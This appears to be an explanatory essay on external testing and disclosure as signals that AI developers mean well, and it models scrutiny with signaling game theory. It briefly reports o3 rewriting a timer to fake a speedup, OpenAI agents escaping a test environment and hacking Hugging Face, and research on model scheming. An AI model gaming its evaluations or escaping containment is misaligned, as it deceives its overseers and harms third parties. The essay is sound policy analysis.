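# External Testing and Disclosure as Signals of Benign Intent in AI

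## What it means to show benign intent by accepting scrutiny

Before selling a new model, an AI company gives it to an outside laboratory for testing. The testers try to make it help with a cyberattack and deceive its users, and they publish what they find. A rival company reads the results and asks what this process proves about the developer.

AI developers and governments often say that their aims are harmless, but other people usually cannot check. They can answer doubters by accepting scrutiny, which means letting outsiders examine their models, computing facilities or internal practices, even though this reveals some secrets, takes time and exposes them to criticism. How strongly this shows benign intent depends on who else would have agreed to it. If a developer with harmful plans would have accepted the same test and looked just as good afterward, outsiders have learned something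 about the model but nothing about the developer's plans.

### Benign intent, safe models and competent developers

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left the AI company OpenAI, set out in October 2024 what a developer would have to show. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, counts an AI system or organisation as benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that:

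- the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that a thief could cause one with it;
- its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate;
- its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate;
- it has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

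Brundage avoided the word "safety" because people in AI often use it to mean avoiding accidents, and he also wanted to cover malicious use.

His list covers matters that are easy to confuse when interpreting a single test result: whether a model is safe, whether its developer is competent, and whether the developer means well. In April 2025, for example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Reward Hacking*, 2025). The finding reflects badly on the model and also bears on OpenAI's competence, since the company had not trained the habit out. But OpenAI published the finding itself in its system card (the document a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities and risks), which counts somewhat in favour of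 the company's honesty. None of this is much evidence about whether OpenAI plans to use its models against anyone.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites a scheme by Mayer and colleagues that divides trustworthiness into benevolence, integrity and ability. Ability does not show what a developer intends. A well-meaning developer may lack it and let its model be stolen, while a developer that wants to exploit people still has reason to test carefully, because it needs models that follow instructions. Benign intent is therefore narrower than Brundage's benignness, since it does not cover accidents and theft. A developer with benign intent has no plan to harm or exploit others, and describes its safeguards and uses truthfully.

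Describing a model truthfully takes more than accurate sentences, because a reader can still come away with too good an opinion of it. This is presumably why Brundage asks for "complete" as well as "accurate" description. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers criticize how Anthropic, another leading developer, reported that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection (malicious text that changes what a model does). The system card reports the decline, but with little emphasis and under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.5.

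### Senders, receivers and types

Economists and political scientists treat situations like this as a game between a sender, here the actor that accepts scrutiny, and a receiver, the rival, government or public that draws a conclusion from it. The sender's type is what it knows about itself that the receiver cannot see. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this idea to the United States, where the relevant part of its type is how far it would want to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the survival of rival states. For scrutiny of AI developers, two types are enough to begin with, benign and ill-intentioned. This is a considerable simplification, because a real company employs people with different aims and its staff changes over time.

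In a signaling model, a sender's type covers only what the sender knows, so a signal cannot convey anything more. A developer knows whether it plans to deceive its customers, but it may not know whether its model is safe. This partly supports an objection to Brundage's framing, which is that looking for ways to show that AI is benign seems to presume that it is, when measurements that could come out either way are more urgently needed. The objection is strong for accidents but weaker for plans and truthfulness, because there the developer already knows the answer and the difficulty is getting others to believe it.

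In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses "signal" for any observable output that carries information about a company, such as its agreement to independent audits. Companies cannot choose which of their acts other people will read as signals, but people can safely infer more from some acts than from others.

Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing and that the receiver cannot check, such as a company's promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. An ill-intentioned company can make the same promise. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and receiver want the same outcome. Rosenstock describes a sender who sees how a coin has landed and a receiver who does not, where both gain if the receiver gets it right. Even arbitrary messages soon acquire a stable meaning between them. Cheap talk becomes less informative as interests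 diverge. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to act as though it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, cheap talk can at best tell the receiver which of seven ranges the truth falls in. At 0.12 there are at most two ranges, and from 0.25 upwards the messages carry no information. The same is true of cheap talk from a developer that wants to seem much safer than it is.

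A costly signal is informative because sending it would harm an ill-intentioned sender more, or benefit it less, than a benign one. For example, letting outside evaluators read a company's internal messages causes an honest company some embarrassment but may ruin a company with a hidden plan. The difference between these harms matters more than their size. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, follows economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on this point. It argues that job candidates' signals are credible insofar as they require knowledge and effort that candidates have in different degrees, and that generative AI threatens this credibility by making the signals easy for everyone to produce.

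Verifiable disclosure is the release of information that others can check, so the sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. For example, a developer can publish how much computing power it used to train a model and let an auditor compare the figure with its data centre records.

Benign and ill-intentioned types of sender separate when they act differently, which lets a receiver tell them apart, and pool when they act alike. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the usual example, from conflicts between states. A state can signal resolve by making a sacrifice that a state less concerned about the issue would not make.

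Whether accepting scrutiny shows benign intent depends largely on the terms. Suppose that testers may examine only one model, which the company picks. An ill-intentioned company risks little by agreeing, because that model need not contain anything incriminating. Both types of company therefore agree, and the rival learns nothing from their agreement. (Brundage mentions this trick, in which a laboratory deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors.) Suppose instead that the testers may interview any employee and read the company's plans. A company with something to hide may then prefer to refuse and live with the suspicion, while a benign company still agrees. Both types may also refuse if scrutiny would reveal too many of even an honest developer's secrets, and then a refusal is no evidence of guilt. Patell and Guest describe pooling, where both types act alike, between states. An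 aggressive government could feign restraint until it has a decisive advantage, then break its word, since it gives up little by behaving well for a few years compared with what it stands to gain. A formal model can state exactly when the two types will act differently, in terms of what each side would lose and the chance that scrutiny would expose a harmful plan.

### The forms of scrutiny and the bodies that carry it out

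Forms of scrutiny differ widely in which models, sites, records and people outsiders may examine. Government testing usually covers one model at a time, before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a US executive order of 2 June 2026 called on companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of such testing, a period that lobbying had reportedly reduced from 90 days. Embedded assessors see more of a company. They are outside evaluators who work inside it with access to some of its internal systems, an arrangement OpenAI piloted in 2026.

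An audit compares an organisation's conduct with a standard. Brundage and colleagues list several possible auditors: a body with government power to impose sanctions, one government agency checking another, a private group of experts, or the company's own staff, if the company publishes at least some of the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the safety and security practices of whole companies, not only the behaviour of one model.

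Companies and states can also accept some scrutiny without admitting visitors, by disclosing information themselves. A company can publish figures for the computing power it uses. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same. States can notify each other before a military exercise or a weapons test, for instance. Diplomats call such notices confidence-building measures, meaning steps that make a state's activities more predictable to others without limiting its weapons.

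Five bodies come up repeatedly in connection with tests of AI models:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government organisation that studies and tests advanced models. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.
- METR is a nonprofit in California, best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.
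- Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for scheming, meaning that a model pursues hidden goals while it appears to cooperate.
- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them.

The public often learns of outside evaluators' findings through the developer. METR's finding about o3 appeared in OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* also includes outside assessments of how well that model could act autonomously. In both cases, OpenAI helped present the evidence about itself.

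Companies also have reasons to accept testing that are unrelated to whether their intent is benign. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety, and even an ill-intentioned company would presumably want a good grade. The company survey in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has six questions on external testing before release.

### How the idea developed

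*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. By 2020 dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to dismiss these as "ethics washing". The report shifted attention from principles to verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and argument. It also asked whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow good practice and not cut corners for an advantage. If nobody can verify this, each company has a reason to cut corners first. The report conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. One of its own sample claims, a promise not to create or sell systems "intended to cause harm", looks hard to verify because intentions cannot be measured directly.

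In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions* turned attention to the sender's choices. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. "Talk is cheap, but inadvertent escalation is costly to all sides," CSET wrote in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. The paper brought costly signals into AI policy from the study of international relations. It used the four types in the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021): tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs.

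CSET's company case study compares decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a detailed system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks liked it, but it was a weak signal of a broader commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET judged that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue.

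That judgement now needs qualifying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called the delay "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). This supports the claim about cost, although Amodei is describing his own company's decision. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022 prompted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. If the report is right, the product that Anthropic withheld to avoid a race helped to start one. It is also difficult to infer intent from the cost. CSET defines a costly signal by what a sender would lose if it broke its word, whereas Spence's argument depends on the signal costing some types of sender more than others. A company that merely needed more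 time to fix its chatbot would have lost the same revenue by waiting, so an observer cannot tell from the loss alone why Anthropic waited.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the study was published, and Altman reprimanded her over it, saying it put the company at risk during a federal investigation, as Futurism relayed from the *New York Times*. Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of the tension between Altman and the board, which removed him that November and soon had to take him back. CSET had warned that not all signals are intentional, and Altman seems to have taken a board member's research as a signal about OpenAI. Toner later called OpenAI's pause in some of its training in August 2026 a positive sign, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing assured similar patience from OpenAI or Anthropic in the future.

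Earlier researchers had examined how to verify particular claims or make a promise credible. In his 2024 essay, Brundage asked what the whole body of evidence would have to establish for a company or an army. He considered the question urgent because it is easier to be careful when you know that others are being careful, and without that knowledge companies and militaries will cut corners to avoid falling behind. He proposed neutral auditors who could vouch for a claim without passing on all the evidence, close tracking of computing power so that no one could run a large secret project alongside the declared ones, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims of benignness. He acknowledged that some militaries might learn how to prove themselves harmless and then choose not to, because deterrence depends on looking dangerous.

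He also wrote that his standard was "far higher" than any pre-release testing in the industry had yet achieved. He wrote this in October 2024, before the embedded assessors of 2026, but the reason still holds for tests of a single model. Such a test can help assess the risk that the model contributes to a catastrophe. It doesn't establish whether the company has told the truth about how people use its technology, what other models it has, and what it intends to do with them.

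## When accepting scrutiny separates well-meaning from ill-meaning developers

Suppose a regulator asks to examine a developer's AI models and records. The developer agrees or refuses, and the regulator then decides how far to trust it. A small model of this exchange shows when the regulator can infer something about the developer's intentions from the answer.

### The acceptance model

The model has five quantities:

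- V is what the regulator's trust is worth to a benign developer, for example because it brings lighter rules or more customers.
- W is what the same trust is worth to an ill-intentioned developer.
- c is the common cost, such as delay, which both types pay.
- q is the exposure probability, the chance that the scrutiny would uncover a harmful plan if there were one.
- L is what an ill-intentioned developer loses on exposure, including the trust it had hoped to win.

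A developer that refuses scrutiny has a payoff of zero. A benign developer accepts if its benefit from accepting, V, exceeds the cost of scrutiny, c. An ill-intentioned developer, whose benefit is W, also faces a probability q of being exposed and losing L, so it accepts only if W > c + qL. Accepting scrutiny therefore separates the two types when V > c and q > (W − c)/L.

Suppose V and W are both 10, c is 4 and L is 30. A benign developer gains 6 by accepting scrutiny. An ill-intentioned one can expect to gain 6 − 30q, so it refuses if q, the chance of discovery, is above 0.2. The threshold is 0.2 because the loss from discovery, L, is five times the 6 it would gain if undetected.

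The common cost cannot separate these two developers by itself. If q is zero, both accept when the cost is below 10 and refuse when it is above 10. A higher common cost makes a given risk of exposure a stronger deterrent, since it leaves less profit to offset that risk. At c = 8, the ill-intentioned developer refuses once q exceeds about 0.07. But at that cost the benign developer's margin has shrunk from 6 to 2, and a little more delay would make it refuse too.

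An ill-intentioned developer may also value trust more than a benign one does, because it gains the ordinary benefits and a chance to exploit people who have lowered their guard. If trust is worth W = 16 to it and the other numbers keep their original values, q must exceed 0.4 to deter it from accepting the examination. If the common cost then rises to 11, the benign developer refuses, because trust is worth only 10 to it, while the ill-intentioned one still accepts if q is below about 0.17. In that case agreeing to the examination signals ill intent, and a regulator who understood this would trust a developer less for agreeing.

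Patell and Guest argue that when a state is on course for a decisive lead in AI, avoiding a preventive attack is worth more to an aggressive state than to a restrained one, because the aggressive state also gains the chance to dominate its rivals. It will therefore match any sunk cost (one paid up front that cannot be recovered) that a restrained state is willing to pay. The same is true of installment costs, which fall due later whatever the state does. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on later conduct. A state that ties its hands pays only if it breaks its word. A state that takes on a reducible cost, such as by placing assets in escrow, pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest warn that even large penalties of this kind may not outweigh what an aggressive state could gain from dominance.

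In the acceptance model, c works like a sunk cost, while qL falls only on a developer with something for testers to find. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for AI agents that advertise their abilities to prospective users. Reliable and unreliable agents separate exactly when keeping up an exaggerated claim costs more than it brings in.

### Spence's job market

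The reasoning goes back to a model of hiring in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot tell which applicants would produce 1 and which would produce 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this example makes nobody more productive. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive one 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units, believing they will produce that much, and pays everyone else 1.

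Meeting the requirement therefore raises pay by 1. Less productive applicants won't meet it if y* is above 1, and more productive applicants will if y*/2 is below 1, which means y* is below 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups completely, and the employer's experience confirms the belief that applicants who meet it are more productive.

A requirement of 1.9 units sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the more productive applicants 0.95 instead of 0.55. Similarly, a regulator that makes scrutiny more burdensome may learn nothing more if the extra burden falls on everyone and the chance of exposure stays the same.

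Education can separate the two kinds of applicant only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone might still buy it, but the employer could learn nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind and the employer assumes that anyone without the usual education will produce 1. Every applicant will then pay for up to 0.5 units to avoid that judgement, and the requirement can persist indefinitely. An external test could become a formality in the same way, with every developer taking it because refusing would look bad.

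Even informative signals can leave everyone worse off. In Spence's hiring model, with equal numbers of more and less productive applicants and no signaling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signaling, the less productive applicants get 1, and the more productive get 2, but education costs them more than 0.5. Similarly, each benign developer could be right to accept scrutiny when asked, even though all of them would be better off if no developer were asked.

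In Spence's example, both kinds of applicant gain the same from the signal but face different costs. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives the more general condition that the net benefit must differ between types. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals make wasteful displays. Collins, in *Economists 1, Biologists 0*, credits Alan Grafen with showing in 1990 that such displays can honestly advertise an animal's quality, and notes that a difference in either costs or benefits is enough. With scrutiny, both may differ, and they may have opposite effects. The risk of exposure makes acceptance less attractive to an ill-intentioned developer, while the chance to abuse the regulator's trust makes it more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on whether qL exceeds W − V.

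If qL is larger than W − V, there is some common cost at which only benign developers accept scrutiny. If qL is smaller, no such cost exists, and any common cost that separates the two types leads only ill-meaning developers to accept. In the example with W = 16, W − V is 6, so q must be above 0.2 for such a cost to exist. With c fixed at 4, q must be above 0.4.

Imitation can also become easier over time. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models this for signals that people produce with AI assistance, and finds that the two types may then pool. If AI tools made it easy to fabricate convincing internal records, q would presumably fall for audits that rely on such records, and the two types could pool there too.

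### From acceptance to belief

Some benign developers refuse scrutiny because they have unusually valuable secrets, and some ill-intentioned ones accept it because they think they can hide their plans from any inspector. A regulator therefore has to estimate how often each type accepts, then combine this with its prior, meaning its belief about the developer's intentions before it hears the answer.

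Let p be the prior probability that a developer is benign, and let a and b be the probabilities that benign and ill-intentioned developers, respectively, accept scrutiny. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer who accepts is benign is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). If the developer refuses, the formula is the same with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, the regulator expects 70 to be benign and 30 to be ill-intentioned. If 90% of the benign developers and 60% of the ill-intentioned ones accept scrutiny, 63 benign and 18 ill-intentioned developers accept, so 78% of those that accept are benign. If only 10% of the ill-intentioned developers accept, the share rises to 63 out of 66, or 95%. The table adds a case where the signal reverses, with illustrative acceptance rates of 10% for benign developers and 60% for ill-intentioned ones.

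| Benign developers that accept | Ill-intentioned developers that accept | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.84 |

In the first row, acceptance raises the regulator's belief that a developer is benign only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.78, while refusal cuts it almost in half. Refusal has the larger effect because most developers accept. But a regulator that treated refusal as proof of ill intent would be wrong about 7 of the 19 developers that refuse.

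The prior also matters a good deal. Suppose a rival initially sees only a 20% chance that the developer is benign. If 90% of benign developers and 10% of ill-meaning ones would accept scrutiny, acceptance raises that estimate to 69%. If 60% of ill-meaning developers would accept, it rises only to 27%. The same act can therefore satisfy a friendly regulator and leave a suspicious rival almost unmoved. All of these figures reflect only the decision to accept, and the findings will provide further evidence.

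The model so far gave an ill-intentioned developer the full value of trust, W, for accepting scrutiny. But if many such developers accept, regulators will trust accepting developers less, which makes accepting less worthwhile. Suppose that W = 16, c = 4, L = 30 and q = 0.3, that the regulator initially believes a developer is benign with probability 0.7, that all benign developers accept, and that the value of trust is proportional to the regulator's belief. An ill-intentioned developer's expected loss from accepting is then 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 13. If no other ill-intentioned developers accepted, the regulator would be certain that any developer that accepted was benign, and accepting would bring in the full 16. If they all accepted, the regulator's belief would stay at 0.7 and accepting would bring in only 11.2. Ill-intentioned developers are indifferent between accepting and refusing when about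 54% of them accept, because the regulator's belief is then 0.81 and trust is worth 13. So an exposure probability below 0.4 can still deter nearly half of ill-intentioned developers from accepting.

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar mixture in an online market. Once a good item is valuable enough, some sellers of worthless items also claim that theirs are good, so sellers' own claims no longer separate the two types completely. Certification by a third party can still separate them. For AI developers, this suggests that as a reputation for safety becomes more valuable, self-description will become less informative and outside examination will matter more.

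### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Much of the theory of costly signals between states concerns threats. For example, a government might mobilise troops or make a public vow to convince a rival that it would fight for a disputed territory. A developer that accepts scrutiny is instead trying to reassure others that its goals are compatible with theirs. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than making threats, though possible.

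In both situations, a signal can be credible even if it penalizes only dishonest senders. A leader who publicly vows to defend an ally will look weak if she backs down, so the vow is risky only if she is bluffing. Military spending can even leave an honest sender better off, because a state that would really fight gets some value from the extra forces, while a bluffer has paid for weapons it doesn't intend to use.

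Honest senders have few easy ways to reassure others. A state that cuts its army to calm a neighbour also exposes itself to other enemies. A treaty that limits both sides equally may not help much, since a hostile state could sign it to gain an advantage. Yoder therefore thinks an arms control agreement has to favour the receiver to be a credible signal. Public promises to a rival are also weaker signals than public threats, because voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking such a promise than for backing down from a threat.

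In the acceptance model, this means that c is often high even for a benign sender. A developer that shows outsiders its methods risks leaks to competitors and thieves, whatever its intentions. If c exceeds V, benign developers refuse, or offer only weak signals that an ill-intentioned developer can easily copy. Yoder gives a historical example of how benign behaviour can look hostile for this reason. Supporting an open world economy is expensive, so a state that wants one may still leave the work to a stronger power. In the late nineteenth century, Britain struggled to tell whether the protectionist United States wanted an open economy but was leaving the work to Britain, or had different goals.

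Reassurance also benefits the sender only if the receiver could otherwise hurt it. A developer that faces no prospect of regulation, boycott or pre-emptive action by rivals has little to gain from being trusted, so V is small and even a modest common cost can lead it to refuse scrutiny. W is not always large either. In the models that Yoder reviews, the most hostile states would rather pursue their aims openly at once than spend years pretending to be harmless. The imitators to worry about are those patient enough to benefit from pretending.

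The receiver may also not know which issue a signal concerns. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of commerce and national identity. The United States cares far more about military power and trade routes than about the islands themselves, so what it concludes about China's wider aims depends on which reason is true. China has an incentive to name a reason that worries the Americans less, whether or not it is true. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

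When states bargain, they have more reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on what they value most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Issue ambiguity would make both refusing and accepting scrutiny harder to interpret. A developer that refuses access can say it is protecting trade secrets, and well-meaning and ill-meaning developers both have reason to say so. A developer that accepts tests of whether its AI helps with cyberattacks may reassure a government that fears them, but a rival mainly worried about a secret military contract would learn little from that acceptance.

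### The more hopeful view

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate why this might be so with a version of his model. Two players each decide whether to cooperate, without knowing the other's type, and receive these payoffs:

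| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to an ill-intentioned player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

An ill-intentioned player loses 1 by cooperating instead of defecting, whatever the other player does. A benign player loses 1 if the other defects but gains 1 if the other cooperates. Both types suffer equally when exploited, but only the ill-intentioned type gains by exploiting others. Benign players are therefore always more willing to risk cooperating.

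The players meet twice, and the first round is a smaller version of the second. If the first round matters too little, ill-intentioned players cooperate in it so that they can cheat when more is at stake. If it matters too much, distrustful benign players won't risk cooperating. At stakes between these extremes, benign players cooperate and ill-intentioned ones defect, so the first round reveals their types. With the payoffs above, if each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, this can happen when the first round is worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If that chance is 10%, the range is 20% to 25%. Kydd's claim that some suitable stakes exist at every level of trust holds here, although the range becomes very narrow as trust falls.

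Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, reply that real conditions are almost never just right, which Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem". Yoder's later, more moderate objections also concern the signals that are actually available. In Kydd's model the stakes can be any size, but a government trying to reassure a rival has to choose from a limited set of treaties, force reductions and promises, most of which hurt it even if it is benign.

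Spence noticed a similar difficulty in the job market. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would not distinguish the productive from the unproductive, and three would cost the productive 1.5, more than the raise of 1 they would get for it. Neither amount would work as a signal, even though education costs the productive less than the unproductive.

Scrutiny seems easier to adjust than disarmament, since a developer can open one set of records this year and another the next, and this somewhat favours Kydd's view. But his first step works because an ill-intentioned player gives something up by cooperating. An ill-intentioned developer gives up nothing by admitting inspectors to a harmless part of its business, however often they come. For the signal to work, even a small first step has to carry some real chance of exposing wrongdoing or prevent some profitable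 abuse.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with human subjects in a laboratory. As the model predicted, benign players were best able to identify each other when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated significantly less often than predicted, and even the most credible signals left them with considerable uncertainty. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in Kydd's theory smaller first-round stakes should have compensated for it. These results may not generalize to governments or AI companies, but they are a reason not to assume that an observer will update as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

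Observers may also respond to the wrong feature of a signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found in experiments that a low sunk cost made a sender no more credible than a free signal did, while a high one made the sender much more credible. The same was true of installment costs and tied hands, and only reducible costs helped even when they were low. Giving more weight to costlier signals makes sense when the cost deters bluffers. But if observers judge scrutiny the same way, a developer could win trust by advertising how much time and money its audits took, even if the auditors had almost no chance of finding anything.

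## What opening up costs, and who bears the cost

A company that accepts outside scrutiny gives up secrets and time, and it risks criticism. Benign and ill-intentioned companies both have trade secrets and release deadlines, so much of the burden is the same for both, and the rest depends on what outsiders would find.

### Leaked secrets

Evaluators with deep access can learn things about a model that its developer did not mean to disclose. For example, a language model scores every possible next word using a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the scores from many queries vary in only as many independent directions as that list has entries. Someone who counts the directions learns the length of the list, which is a clue to the model's size. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini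 and colleagues, who showed in 2024 how to recover such details from a model already in commercial use.

Evaluators with full access to a model's internals might reconstruct its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Evaluators who can retrain a model or probe its safety filters also learn how to get past those filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries can probably keep the risk down.

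Evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI worry about this, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They have discussed having employees watch outside evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at the same time. Such a ban would also leave fewer people able to compare companies' practices.

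These losses are greatest for the company with the most valuable secrets, whatever its intentions. An ill-intentioned company that had fallen behind its rivals would lose little by showing its code, while a benign leader might lose a great deal. A person who knew of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Honest companies may have good reasons to redact, which dishonest ones can also cite to lower the chance of exposure.

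### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may bear some of the burden of scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack. On 1 October, Sinkewicz (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group.

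The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and two of them had helped investigate the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it did not give details or put the reason in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter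 in which the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces their statement, in which they do not say what the breach was.

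Outsiders therefore cannot tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, bringing in evaluators gave its staff more chances to mishandle secrets, a risk for any developer that does the same. If the researchers' account is right, the company punished people for helping with scrutiny it had invited. Either way, the remaining employees may tell evaluators less, which would lower the chance of exposure and help a company with something to hide.

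OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggests that clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups would be a better early test. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed an agreement giving METR and three other evaluators access to its internal models and systems, which counts against that fear.

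### Delay

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious faults, but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window allows both, but the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the evaluators examined.

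Reviews can also take longer than planned. METR and Redwood were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face attack. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the review grew to three visits totalling six days, and they received fuller transcripts only during the final visit, according to Reuters. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have had to judge the attack from incomplete records.

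Evaluations take up employees' time too. Someone has to set up secure access, oversee the evaluators and answer their questions, and the people with the right experience may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison and using standard terms, which would save negotiation.

The commercial cost of waiting depends on how quickly competitors catch up. If a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for six weeks, a one-week delay shortens that lead by a sixth and a delay of 20 business days shortens it by two-thirds, unless the evaluation runs alongside other work that would have held up the release anyway. Florida claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model a one-week evaluation in 2024, instead of months of testing, to launch a day before Google's new model. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit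 against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

Delaying a release for testing may hurt an ill-intentioned developer less than a benign one. The delay holds back sales, but the company can often use the model internally in the meantime. A developer that depends on sales loses revenue every day, while one that wants the model for a secret purpose can begin using it.

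A longer evaluation can still distinguish benign developers from ill-intentioned ones if it is more likely to uncover a harmful plan. As before, suppose trust is worth 10 and an ill-intentioned developer loses 30 if exposed. If a one-week evaluation costs 2 and has a 10% chance of uncovering the plan, that developer expects to gain 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and accepts. If a four-week evaluation costs 8 and has a 30% chance of uncovering it, the developer expects to lose 7 and refuses, while a benign developer still gains 2.

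### Criticism and lawsuits

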